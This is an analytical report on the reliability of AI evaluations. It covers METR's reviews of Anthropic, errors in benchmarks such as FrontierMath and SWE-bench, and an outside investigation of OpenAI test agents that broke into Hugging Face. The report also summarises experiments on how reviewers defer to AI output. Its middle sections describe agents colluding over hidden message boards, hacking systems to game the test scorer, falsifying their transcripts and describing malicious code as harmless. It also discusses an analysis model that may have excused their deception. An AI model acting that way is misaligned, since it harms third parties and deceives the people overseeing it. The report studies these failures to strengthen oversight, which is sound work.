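The May review is also METR's harshest. METR concluded that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate to support its conclusion about automated research. Besides the problems with the answers, the survey's wording could have nudged staff towards low estimates. One heading referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI systems could carry out all of the research while people still chose its direction, which alone might speed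 up AI progress dramatically.

METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion in all three reviews, which doesn't show whether it was captured. METR publicly said that a company it depends on for access had made a poor argument, and a captured evaluator would probably have been gentler. But none of its published objections would have required Anthropic to do anything drastic, so they may have done Anthropic little harm. A review in which METR thought the risk was high would be a stronger test of its independence.

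Anthropic doesn't have to invite such a review. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, could have requested an external review of the August 2026 risk report. The blogger thezvi noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the trust had not done so when the risk report came out.

### Known errors and who found them

Several errors in AI evaluation are well enough documented to give their size:

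| Where the error was | Size | Who found it |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a mathematics test by Epoch AI | Errors in 42% of problems | Epoch AI, with help from AI |
| SWE-bench Verified, a programming test | Faulty marking in at least 59.4% of 138 audited problems | OpenAI |
| METR's time horizons, a measure of AI ability | Correction lowered recent values by up to 20% | METR |
| Anthropic's staff survey | One of 16 answers miscounted | METR |

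FrontierMath consists of difficult problems that mathematicians wrote and checked. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. After a human review, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* put the final figure at 42%. Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338. *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a blog post by the digital agency Digital Applied and so a weak source, reports that earlier human checks had flagged only about one problem in 20.

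According to the same post, scores rose across the board after the correction, while the ranking of models stayed broadly the same. The errors therefore made little difference to someone choosing between two models, but anyone using the scores to judge how good AI had become at mathematics would have underestimated it. In a safety evaluation, underestimating an AI's abilities is more dangerous than overestimating them.

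Much of this looks like honest error. A typical problem takes a specialist hours, and the hardest take days, so checking hundreds of them is expensive. The AI models that helped with the 2026 review are also much better than those available when Epoch wrote the test. But Epoch could have asked a second mathematician to solve each problem without seeing the answer. If that would have caught many of the errors, some of the failure was due to incompetence, or at least too small a budget.

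FrontierMath also raises the question of capture, because OpenAI funded its development and has exclusive access to some of the problems. Epoch disclosed the funding in December 2024, on the same day that OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25%, compared with a previous best of 2%. Outsiders couldn't tell whether access to the problems had contributed to the jump. Epoch withheld some problems from OpenAI so that it could check such results itself.

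OpenAI's money did not necessarily cause the errors, which lowered its own scores as well as other developers'. A test slanted in OpenAI's favour would be unlikely to do that. The late disclosure was a failure of independence, but its effect on the scores is unknown. Epoch lists OpenAI as a partner for a "FrontierMath Data Audit" in 2026, so OpenAI was also involved in checking the test. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* warns that the line between developing an evaluation and conducting it can blur. OpenAI helped pay for FrontierMath, which an outside evaluator then used to score OpenAI's models.

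In 2026 OpenAI also audited two tests in which models fix problems in real software, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. It examined 138 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, choosing ones that models often failed. At least 82 of them (59.4%) had faulty automatic checks that rejected correct solutions. The rate for the whole test is probably lower, because problems that models often fail are more likely to be faulty, but those 82 alone make up 16% of the test.

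OpenAI had a stake in the result. A developer auditing a test that its own models take has more reason to examine the questions they fail than those they pass by luck, so the audit will tend to find faults that cost the models points. A developer may also want to retire a test on which its competitors do well. However, OpenAI also reported that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which would make scores too high, including those of its own models.

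It isn't clear whether the faulty checks came from incompetence or honest error. OpenAI itself created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having programmers screen an older test for bad problems. A more careful team might have caught the remaining ones, depending on how hard they were to spot at the time. The models' exposure to the test during training is easier to excuse, because anyone who publishes a test runs that risk.

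METR defines a model's time horizon as the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions a research note on how modelling assumptions affect time-horizon results. In March 2026 METR corrected an error, lowering recent models' horizons by up to 20%, so a model it had put at ten hours might drop to eight. If horizons double every four months, a 20% drop is less than six weeks of progress. This looks like an honest error in a difficult measurement. It made models look more capable than they were, so it doesn't undermine METR's agreement with Anthropic that the risk was low.

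The miscounted survey answer is harder to classify, because one wrong count isn't enough to tell carelessness from bias. Counting 16 answers takes no special skill, so carelessness is a likely explanation. But the mistake favoured Anthropic, and the people who summarised the survey worked there. They may have been too ready to assume that a colleague who hadn't answered the question would have agreed with the rest.

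Epoch and METR looked for mistakes in their own work and published what they found. An evaluator with no published corrections may be very accurate, or may never have checked. We therefore can't infer from published corrections how common errors are, or that Epoch and METR are worse than evaluators that have published none. A customer who avoided every evaluator that has published a correction might end up with a worse one.

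Some failures do harm beyond a wrong score. During tests by a contractor called Irregular, models from Meta and Google entered the systems of real companies. Such a test should keep the model away from everyone who hasn't agreed to take part. The failure was incompetence if routine checks beforehand would have revealed the gap in isolation, and an honest error if a competent team couldn't have foreseen it. The intrusions alone don't show which it was, or how far the contractor and the developers were each responsible for the setup. Capture is an unlikely cause because nobody involved had anything to gain from an intrusion, but it could still affect what the public learns afterwards.

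## The investigation of OpenAI's agents in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI then let three outsiders investigate: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, who worked on contract for METR. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms they accepted, the evidence they received and several of their own mistakes.

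### The attack

OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must break into a program through a specific weakness. The test's designers estimate that 30–40% of the programs can't be broken into that way. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave each other messages. Between July 8 and July 13 they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, mostly about how to cheat. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, apparently mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. About 95% of the attacking agents ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI calls its "highly-persistent internal model", and the other 5% ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

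### The terms of the investigation

On July 29, OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test contributed. OpenAI asked for the last one. The others resemble questions that METR had already published for such investigations.

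The agreement left out three other topics on METR's list: whether the attack was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. It also left out OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes.

OpenAI set the start date at June 26, when it said an agent first gained administrator access to one of its internal systems, and the end date at July 13, when it said the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place. But agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, and they kept breaking into OpenAI's own systems after July 13.

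The investigation's end date affected what the investigators could find. They reported that they never saw the agents complete one of their main cheating schemes. In *Inside the OpenAI agent swarm that hacked Hugging Face* (Patel and Cotra, 2026), Cotra says she later read in OpenAI's report that agents based on a different model found the old messages on July 19, built on them and made the scheme's missing step work. The investigators' finding was accurate for the period they studied, but a reader could easily take it to mean that the scheme had failed for good.

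The three spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits and spoke with nine of its researchers in some depth. They took no payment, in line with METR's usual policy, but they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They could request data but couldn't retrieve it from OpenAI's systems themselves.

The investigators also couldn't run the research model behind most of the attack. OpenAI had deactivated it and said its own researchers couldn't use it either. So the investigators couldn't test, for example, whether the model would have behaved differently if all its tasks had been possible.

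OpenAI let the investigators describe the general scope and terms of their work, but it could redact any other information that wasn't already public. It withheld some details of how it had trained and used the research model. It also allowed only 30 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, down from over 100 in the private version, and the investigators paraphrased some of the rest. They state that, apart from redactions marked in the text, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

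OpenAI also sent comments or edits on drafts four times, and the investigators revised some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response. Unlike with some of its Anthropic reviews, METR published only the final version, so readers can't see how much the tone changed.

### Future access and the wording of the report

METR depends on good relationships with AI companies, and the investigators knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after another serious incident. They admit in a footnote that these concerns "impacted judgment calls we made while navigating the drafting, editing and redaction process", but they stand by their substantive claims and conclusions.

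The evaluators' motive need not have been selfish, since the public also benefits if developers keep giving outsiders access. But wanting to keep that access can affect a report in much the same way as a fee.

Readers know from the admission which way the report probably leans, but not how far, because the investigators don't list the judgement calls.

### From 285 transcripts to 1,300

On their first visit, the investigators started with about 80 transcripts and an incomplete copy of the message board. They asked for more, and OpenAI gave them about 200 further transcripts and a much fuller copy of the board, which arrived late on the last day. They wrote in their first draft that they couldn't draw confident conclusions, partly because they didn't know how OpenAI had put the data together.

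On August 3, the investigators proposed a broader set of data. OpenAI preferred to continue with the existing transcripts because assembling the rest would have taken much longer. The investigators agreed on the condition that they could describe the gaps.

During the second visit, OpenAI explained that it had found the roughly 285 transcripts by searching for "indicators corresponding to intrusion steps", such as mentions of Hugging Face or the weaknesses the agents used. This is a sensible way to start looking for an attack, but it is more likely to find the parts the searchers already know about.

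The investigators then tested how much was missing from the 285 transcripts. They drew 100 random messages from the board, excluding files, and searched the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could trace only three of those. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages about the attack and traced 25% of them. Allowing for missed matches, it estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.

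After this, OpenAI invited the investigators back for a third visit and gave them 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had. The new selection rule was to include every ExploitGym transcript from July 7 to July 13 that contained the address of the main message board. Together the two sets came to about 1,300 transcripts.

The larger set changed what the investigators believed as well as how sure they were. They learned that "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing in the messages, was the name of an agent that had organised the work of hundreds of others. They had thought it was a stage in one of the agents' projects. They also discovered that agents had falsified parts of the transcripts.

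### What tracing the messages could and couldn't test

The investigators repeated the test on the larger set with another 100 random messages. An AI system searched the transcripts and found the exact action that produced each of 93 messages. It found a likely author for six more and nothing for the last one. The investigators concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board. They estimated that the transcripts recorded only a bit over 90% of that activity, because many transcripts had gaps or ended early.

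This is good evidence for a sample of 100. If the agents in the set had written only 95% of the messages, the chance of seeing at most one failure would be about 4%.

But the test measured coverage of one message board, and could not detect several other kinds of gap:

- An agent that attacked Hugging Face without ever using the board would have left no message to trace, and the search for the board's address would have missed its transcript too. The earlier search for signs of intrusion may have caught some agents like this.
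- Agents also communicated in other places. The investigators thought this was a small share of the total, but they did not carefully check OpenAI's estimate of how much the main board contained.
- OpenAI copied the board on July 20. By July 19, agents had gained access that probably let them delete or change messages. The investigators saw no successful deletion and thought it unlikely, but couldn't rule it out.
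- A random sample of messages mostly represents the agents that wrote a lot. An agent that wrote two messages and did something terrible would probably not appear in it.

Identifying which agent wrote a message also doesn't show that the agent's transcript is accurate. At least 96 transcripts, over 7% of the set, contained falsified entries. Agents had found ways to make a transcript show false results, and eventually a different command from the one the computer had run. They seem to have wanted to fool the automatic scorer, because they wrongly expected it to read their transcripts.

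All the falsified entries that the investigators found were small, obvious tests, and the agents wrote openly about them in their reasoning. The real number is probably higher, because the AI search that found the 96 transcripts missed some cases the investigators knew about. A skilful enough falsification might leave no trace, but if agents had made any, the investigators would have expected to find some moderately skilful attempts too.

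Evaluators usually check a summary against the raw record. That check is weaker if the agents under investigation can alter the record, so developers should keep a copy that agents can't reach.

### GPT-5.6 Sol as investigator

*Humans can’t fight AI with AI* (Albergotti, 2026), a column for the news site Semafor, compares the length of the transcripts to about 10,000 novels. At eight hours a novel, one person would need about 40 years of full-time work to read them. The investigators had six days on site, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that had powered about 5% of the attackers.

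The investigators used it as an analysis agent, an AI system that searches, classifies and summarises records for people. It searched every transcript for twelve kinds of behaviour, such as deceiving humans or tampering with transcripts. For each kind, it picked out the most relevant entries, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Another analysis agent read the highest-rated entries and a random selection of others, and wrote up its conclusions. The investigators then read some of these accounts and some of the entries behind them.

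The investigators also read many messages and some randomly chosen stretches of transcript themselves. But the analysis agents wrote well over a thousand pages, which were often hard to follow and often didn't highlight the most important findings. For three of the twelve searches, the investigators didn't have time to read and use much of the analysis. They write that in practice they had to defer substantially to the analysis agents.

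One analysis agent missed a large amount of data while preparing an early chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another made up differences between two sets of transcripts and reported them. A search for agents that had considered warning a human returned ten cases, of which only three to six were real.

The investigators could check some of the work against known answers. The transcripts didn't record when each action happened, so analysis agents helped build a method for estimating the times from clues such as clock readings. To test the method, the investigators hid about 139,000 known times from it, one by one, and found that half of its estimates were within about 12 seconds. Estimates near the beginning and end of transcripts were less accurate, and some could be hours off. The investigators had no known answers for questions such as whether an agent was being deceptive.

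In one case, an attacking agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to private Hugging Face code, and described the change as harmless diagnostics. The analysis agent that wrote up the episode didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked another analysis agent to review the same behaviour, it replied that the first may have made the behaviour sound too concerning, because the attacker had approval from "the board" (the message board where other agents were planning the attack) and may have thought it had the code owner's approval too.

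Albergotti compares this to excusing a bank robber because the other robbers approved the job. The investigators have no specific evidence that either analysis agent understated the deception on purpose. The episode is a clear case of correlated error. Using another developer's model might have reduced the risk, although OpenAI would have had reason not to send confidential transcripts to a competitor. It could have avoided that problem by running a publicly downloadable model itself.

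The findings don't all depend on the analysis agents to the same degree. Wijk and colleagues describe the methods behind each of these:

| Finding | How the investigators reached it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Agents posted over 70,000 messages and files | Counted entries on the board, using text patterns to group them | Analysis agents wrote most of the patterns |
| About 700 agents joined the attack | GPT-5.6 Sol classified the transcripts | No published error rate |
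| Of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, 97 wanted access to the scorer or information about it | Analysis agents labelled each agent's reasons | The investigators had no time to check the labels in detail |
| Agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans | GPT-5.6 Sol searched the transcripts for deception | It could have missed or excused rare cases |

The last finding, that deception was rare, is the least secure. A reader can check a reported case of deception in the transcript, but a report that such cases are rare depends on how well the search worked. This search used a model that had already excused deceptive behaviour and missed known cases of falsification.

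### The limits the investigators state

Wijk and colleagues give reasons for caution about their use of analysis agents. They expect that the agents made other errors that nobody has caught. They also think a reasonable human researcher with similar instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the errors they found.

They also worry that the analysis agents' biases affected their own impressions. GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the perspective of the agent whose transcript it was reading. Its choice of examples may therefore have made the attackers seem better intentioned than they were, or their teamwork more impressive. These biases would push a reader's view of the danger in opposite directions, so the real situation was not necessarily worse than the report suggests.

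Finally, the investigators could not rule out that the analysis agents were deceiving them. GPT-5.6 Sol had cooperated with other agents in the attack, and reading about that cooperation might have made it more likely to side with them again. The investigators noticed no lies but weren't confident they would have detected any.

The investigators got somewhat better results by changing their instructions to the analysis agents. Better instructions help with carelessness and perhaps with bias, but offer little protection against a model that is trying to mislead its users.

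### Whether the investigation was independent

Critics argue that the investigation was not independent. OpenAI chose the dates, agreed to the questions, supplied the data and the model that analysed it, and could redact the result. It could also refuse to invite the same people next time. Some critics want an outside body with powers like those of transport accident investigators, whose access doesn't depend on the company's goodwill. They also object that OpenAI can advertise the investigation as independent without accepting the scrutiny that the word implies.

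The choice of questions supports their case. Six of the seven are about the agents and their instructions, and the other is about a test that outsiders designed. None is about whether OpenAI should have noticed the attack sooner, or whether its safeguards and response were adequate. Honest answers to all seven could still leave out most of what a regulator would want to know about the company.

The investigators don't claim to have answered those questions. They did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims. They argue that they added evidence the public would not otherwise have had. OpenAI gave them more than a thousand transcripts that it said were unredacted, including the agents' reasoning, and twice invited them back when they found gaps. It also raised their limit for running its models from 40 million to 400 million tokens (pieces of text) a minute. In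 a short summary published under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) writes that OpenAI's sharing of data and access to staff set "an excellent precedent".

The best evidence for this defence is the test that traced messages to their authors, which showed that the first transcripts covered less than a third of the relevant activity. OpenAI confirmed the result and provided more transcripts. Outsiders found this gap and disclosed it publicly, although OpenAI's staff might have found it without help, since their own investigation was still under way. A report by OpenAI alone would have given readers less reason to believe that anyone had looked for such gaps.

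The investigators have an interest in describing their work as a success. If other developers take the whole arrangement as a precedent, they will copy OpenAI's control over dates and redactions along with its openness about transcripts. OpenAI's pledge a few weeks later to admit embedded evaluators could lead to deeper access, but by itself it leaves open who decides what those evaluators may publish.

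Both sides have a point, because they compare the investigation with different alternatives. It was probably much better than a report by OpenAI alone, and much weaker than an investigation by a body that could demand evidence and publish without permission. It is accurate to call the investigation "external", but anyone who calls it "independent" should also mention the terms on which it was conducted.

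Albergotti makes a different criticism, writing that the hope of using AI against rogue AI "just got a real-world test, and came up short". Greenblatt himself half-jokingly called the work a "slop-vestigation", after "slop", a common word for careless AI output. But the analysis agents let three people reconstruct several days of activity by about 1,200 agents, roughly 700 of them attackers. The three could not have read enough to do this on their own in the time they had. The case is better evidence against trusting such agents without checking their work than against using them at all.

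### How much one case can prove

This single well-documented case is enough to show that a cooperating developer can still omit most of the relevant activity from its first selection of evidence, and that a second AI reviewer can make the first one's mistake worse.

It can't show how often these things happen or why GPT-5.6 Sol was so charitable. The model may have favoured agents like itself, any model may tend to adopt the viewpoint of a long transcript, or the instructions may have been poor. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to give the same transcripts to several models and to human readers, including some cases where the researchers already know what happened. A later benchmark begins to measure how reliable AI investigators are.

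The case also provides little evidence of how much wanting future access affected the report. The investigators admit that it influenced their drafting, but nobody wrote a second report on the same evidence without that concern. Even comparing the private drafts with the published text would show only the changes made after the first draft, and investigators who expect a company to read their work may soften it before they write anything down.

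OpenAI volunteered for this investigation. There are no comparable reports on developers that refuse outside investigators, so published cases will tend to come from more cooperative companies or from incidents that a company couldn't keep secret. Hugging Face had already disclosed this attack on July 16, two weeks before the investigators arrived.

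## Experiments with people who review machine output

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt caught some of their analysis agents' mistakes, but nobody knows how many they missed. In an experiment, researchers know the right answers in advance, so they can count the mistakes reviewers miss.

A human reviewer who relies on a machine might accept a wrong recommendation, overlook what a summary leaves out, or reach a different verdict because of the examples the machine picked. By far the most evidence is about wrong recommendations, and it comes from medicine, hiring and reasoning tests. Researchers have also compared many machine-written summaries with their sources, but have less often tested how the summaries affect readers. There is the least evidence on how machine-selected examples affect verdicts.

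### Doctors who receive wrong suggestions

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other available evidence contradicts it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, traces the idea to aviation research and treats a study of breast X-rays as the clearest experimental estimate of the bias.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, using a standard set of categories. Each image came with a suggested category that the radiologists believed an AI system had produced. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

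| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists misjudged more than half of the images that came with a wrong suggestion. These figures compare right suggestions with wrong ones, so part of each gap may be there because right suggestions helped. The researchers also made up the suggestions, and a real product might be wrong much less often than 12 times in 40. That would leave fewer errors to catch, but it could make radiologists less suspicious.

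Experience gave better protection in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) in 20 brain scans, once with AI and once without. When the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, the share of scans rated as unremarkable fell from 63% to 23% among inexperienced readers but stayed at 63% among very experienced ones. Each of these percentages comes from only 30 readings, so a smaller effect on experts is still possible.

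*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial with real patients in which researchers compared the clinical notes of physicians who had a chatbot's assessment with the notes of physicians who didn't. A statistical classifier could barely do better than chance at telling the two sets apart, which is good evidence against wholesale copying in ordinary practice. But the comparison doesn't isolate the cases in which the chatbot was wrong, so it doesn't show how well physicians catch its errors.

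### Overseers who ignore the machine

Human oversight can also fail when people don't defer to the machine. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Germany and Italy to choose between pairs of applicants for jobs or loans (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*).

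The applicants were members of the public who had earlier added up numbers under time pressure, or decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals earned more if they picked applicants who had done well. Some chose without help. Others had a "generic" AI that took gender and nationality into account and favoured men and Germans, or a "fair" AI that ignored both. The researchers told the professionals which kind they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

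The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic one, and they didn't follow either very closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned significantly more by always following the AI. Gaudeul and colleagues interpret this as "algorithm aversion", an unwillingness to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias.

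The generic AI still changed the outcome. Professionals working alone tended to favour women, while those with the generic AI favoured men and also discriminated against Italians. With the fair AI, the gender bias disappeared but a nationality bias remained. EU Policy Lab's *Fair decision making* (2024) accurately reports that overseers "largely ignored AI advice", but the advice still did harm because a weak influence on each choice was enough to reverse the gender bias overall.

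A hiring experiment at the University of Washington seems to have found more deference. According to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, a trade-press report, participants chose three of five candidates to interview. Four of the five had equal credentials, and participants' choices followed the bias in simulated AI suggestions. When candidates are equally good, a suggestion may be the only thing that separates them, and following it seems harmless. The professionals in Germany and Italy had more information to use, including education, income and an interview score.

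AI evaluators probably can't assume that their reviewers will trust machine output too much, or that they will trust it too little. An investigator who distrusts AI may dismiss a correct warning from an analysis agent, which in a safety evaluation could be worse than accepting a false one.

### Pay, feedback and effort

Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026) summarises three experiments that Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton School ran with more than 1,300 people. Participants worked on reasoning problems whose obvious answer is wrong. Some could consult a chatbot that the researchers had secretly set to give either the right answer or a confident wrong one. People who consulted it were 25 percentage points more accurate than people without AI when it was right, and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong.

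People who consulted the chatbot accepted its right answers 93% of the time and its wrong ones 80% of the time, according to Gizmodo's *Cognitive surrender is a new and useful term*. They had only a limited ability to tell the two apart. Access to the chatbot made people more confident, even though it was wrong about half the time.

In the third experiment, half of the 450 participants received a 20-cent bonus for a right answer and immediately learned whether they had been right. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports that this half rejected 42% of the wrong answers, compared with 20% for the others. Because the same participants received both the bonus and the feedback, the experiment can't separate the effects of the two, as with the reforms in Gujarat.

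*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) suggests that feedback matters a lot. Participants answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and facts, then discussed five of them with an adviser. In the first experiment, the adviser was GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model that has since been retired. The researchers told it which answer to argue for. That answer was always right for some participants, always wrong for others, and right half the time for the rest.

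Across the four experiments, participants who learned the correct answer after each conversation followed a reliable assistant 67% of the time and an unreliable one 21% of the time. Without feedback, the assistant that was always wrong persuaded people 48% of the time, and the one that was always right persuaded them 38% of the time. People apparently couldn't tell from the conversations alone whether their assistant was reliable.

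Feedback only partly reduced people's reliance on the assistant. In the first experiment, the share of disagreements in which participants followed the always-wrong assistant fell from 56% on the first question to 35% on the fourth, then rose to 61% on the fifth. Participants had answered the first four questions with confidence, whereas the researchers chose a fifth that each participant was unsure about. People had learned to distrust the assistant, but many still followed it when they had no firm view of their own. Reviewers of AI evaluations will often lack a firm view too.

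Participants with the always-wrong assistant noticed that it was often wrong, but could not tell whether it was making mistakes or following instructions. On a seven-point scale, they rated "made errors" 5.7 and "was instructed to argue for an incorrect answer" 5.9. An investigator who suspects an analysis agent of deception may also find it hard to distinguish deception from error.

Conversations also persuaded people much more than a single line stating the AI's answer. A reviewer who questions an analysis agent about its findings may therefore become more convinced without being better informed, unless the questions lead the reviewer back to the raw record.

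The participants were students with no access to reference works, and their conversations lasted little more than a minute on average. The researchers also picked questions that people tend to get wrong. A professional evaluator with time and the original transcripts should do better. But evaluators seldom learn whether they were right, and a wrong judgement that a model is safe may go undiscovered for years. Planted cases with known answers, like the hidden tests some forensic laboratories use, could give them some feedback.

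Human review also works better when checking is easy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with AI suggestions. They corrected fewer of the AI's errors when corrections took extra effort, and when they viewed AI more favourably. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research finding that explanations can make people rely too much on AI, but that they help when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with solving the problem from scratch. Asking people to commit to their own answer before they see the AI's also reduces over-reliance.

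A reviewer should also be free to conclude that the evidence is too weak to decide. Another experiment's result is the title of its paper, *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know", even when the advice is wrong and accuracy is incentivized* (2026).

### Convincing answers that aren't more correct

Developers often train models on human feedback. People rate a model's answers, and training makes the model give more answers like the ones they rated highly. If raters can't always tell whether an answer is right, this training rewards answers that look right.

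In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues gave people three to ten minutes to judge a model's answers to questions about a long text or its solutions to programming problems. After training on human feedback, the model was no better at these tasks, but people approved its wrong answers more often, by 24 percentage points on the text questions and 18 on the programming problems. Nobody had told the model to mislead anyone. With a whole day instead of a few minutes, people might have caught many of these errors.

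In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues found a related pattern in a much larger study of 19 models and almost 77,000 people. The training and prompting methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. The researchers were trying to increase persuasion, so their results don't show how often this pattern arises by accident. Jones and colleagues also found that true claims gave their assistants an advantage only when participants were already very confident in their own answer.

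An analysis agent's report that reads well is therefore not much evidence that the agent read the transcripts correctly.

### What readers of a summary miss

In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 machine-written summaries of scientific texts with the originals. Most of the ten models drew broader conclusions than the originals, even when the prompt asked for accuracy. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B did so in 26–73% of cases. Newer models tended to do worse than older ones, but the newest models tested are now well over a year old, and today's models may differ.

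The same error would matter in an AI evaluation. An evaluator might write, "In 40 runs without internet access, the agent did not try to copy itself." If a summary shortens this to "The agent does not try to copy itself," it omits the number of runs and the lack of internet access, which may explain the result. Readers can't tell that these details are missing unless they know the original included them.

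Summaries can also change the tone of a text. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) tested models that are now old, comparing their summaries of news interviews and Amazon product reviews with the originals. Most models changed the framing, for example from neutral to negative, in 14.5–16% of cases, and one small model did so in 34.5%.

Such comparisons measure the summaries, not the people who read them. A later version of the same work includes an experiment in which some people read product reviews and others read machine-written summaries of them. The summary readers said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for the review readers. The difference is large, but the experiment was small, and saying that one would buy a headset is very different from judging whether an AI system is safe. Researchers could run the same experiment with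 evaluation transcripts and ask both groups how serious the agent's behaviour was.

In *LLM or Human?* (2026), readers couldn't reliably distinguish research abstracts written by people from those written by a language model. When they knew who had written each one, 55% chose the abstract that a person had written and a model had edited. Readers were also less likely to choose the abstract they had examined first, perhaps because they had read it more critically.

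Some people say they trust machine-written summaries without further human checking. Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026) built a system that helps researchers review scientific literature and stops at several points for a person to approve its work. In *Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, 63 people, mostly software engineering students and researchers, tried it for about 15 minutes. When asked how far they trusted its summaries and reports without further human checking, 22 (34.9%) answered 4 or 5 on a five-point scale, and 19 answered 1 or 2.

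This is a stated attitude, and Islam and colleagues did not observe whether anyone skipped a check. No participant completed a full review, so none had a real publication at stake. People might check more carefully when their name is on the result, or less carefully after finding no errors in a hundred checks.

### Which cases reach the reviewer

Organisations that use AI to sort large numbers of documents often plan to have people review only the uncertain cases. *Beyond accuracy* (Yorke, 2026) shows how much this plan depends on technical choices the reviewer may never hear about.

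Yorke had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, sort 1,200 questions to the British prime minister into 21 policy topics. She compared eight reasonable set-ups, some with examples in the prompt and some without, and all eight matched human coders on 68–70% of questions. She then applied the same hypothetical review rule to each set-up, sending a question to a person if the model's score for its label fell below 0.99. The rule flagged between 0.9% and 41.0% of questions, depending on the set-up.

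If every disagreement with the human coders counts as an error, her figures allow a rough estimate of how many errors a reviewer would see. The default set-up made about 365 errors, and the rule would have sent about 240 of them to a person. When the model reasoned step by step, it made about 378 errors, and the rule would have sent only about 6 of them. An organisation using either set-up could truthfully claim that people review the uncertain cases.

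Part of the difference has a technical cause. When the model reasoned first, Yorke's method may have read the score before the model reached its final answer. The result therefore doesn't show that step-by-step reasoning generally makes models overconfident, though an organisation could easily read the score too early as well.

Selecting which questions to score can also make a system look better than it is. When Yorke kept only the questions on which all eight set-ups agreed, the default set-up's accuracy rose from 69.6% to 79.0%, though no labels changed. The agreement was weak evidence that a label was correct, because every set-up used the same model. On 191 questions, all eight agreed on a label that differed from the human coders' label.

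Yorke studied one task and one model, without human reviewers, so her results show that a machine's selection can change the evidence, but not that it changes anyone's verdict. In one case, OpenAI's first selection of transcripts did mislead outside investigators about what they were looking at.

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports economic experiments in which one player learned a number and chose whether to show it to a second player, who otherwise had to guess it. In theory, the second player should assume that a hidden number is bad. Players did hide bad numbers, but those guessing were not suspicious enough unless they got repeated feedback. Reviewers may be just as slow to suspect a machine's selection of evidence, and perhaps slower, since a search program has no obvious motive to hide anything.

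Researchers could ask three groups of reviewers the same question about the same raw record. One group would read a random sample, another would read examples picked by an AI system, and the third would read the AI's examples and an explanation of how it picked them. If the explanation brought the third group's verdicts close to the first group's, explaining the selection might be enough. Otherwise, reviewers would need random samples as well.

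### When critiques and debate help

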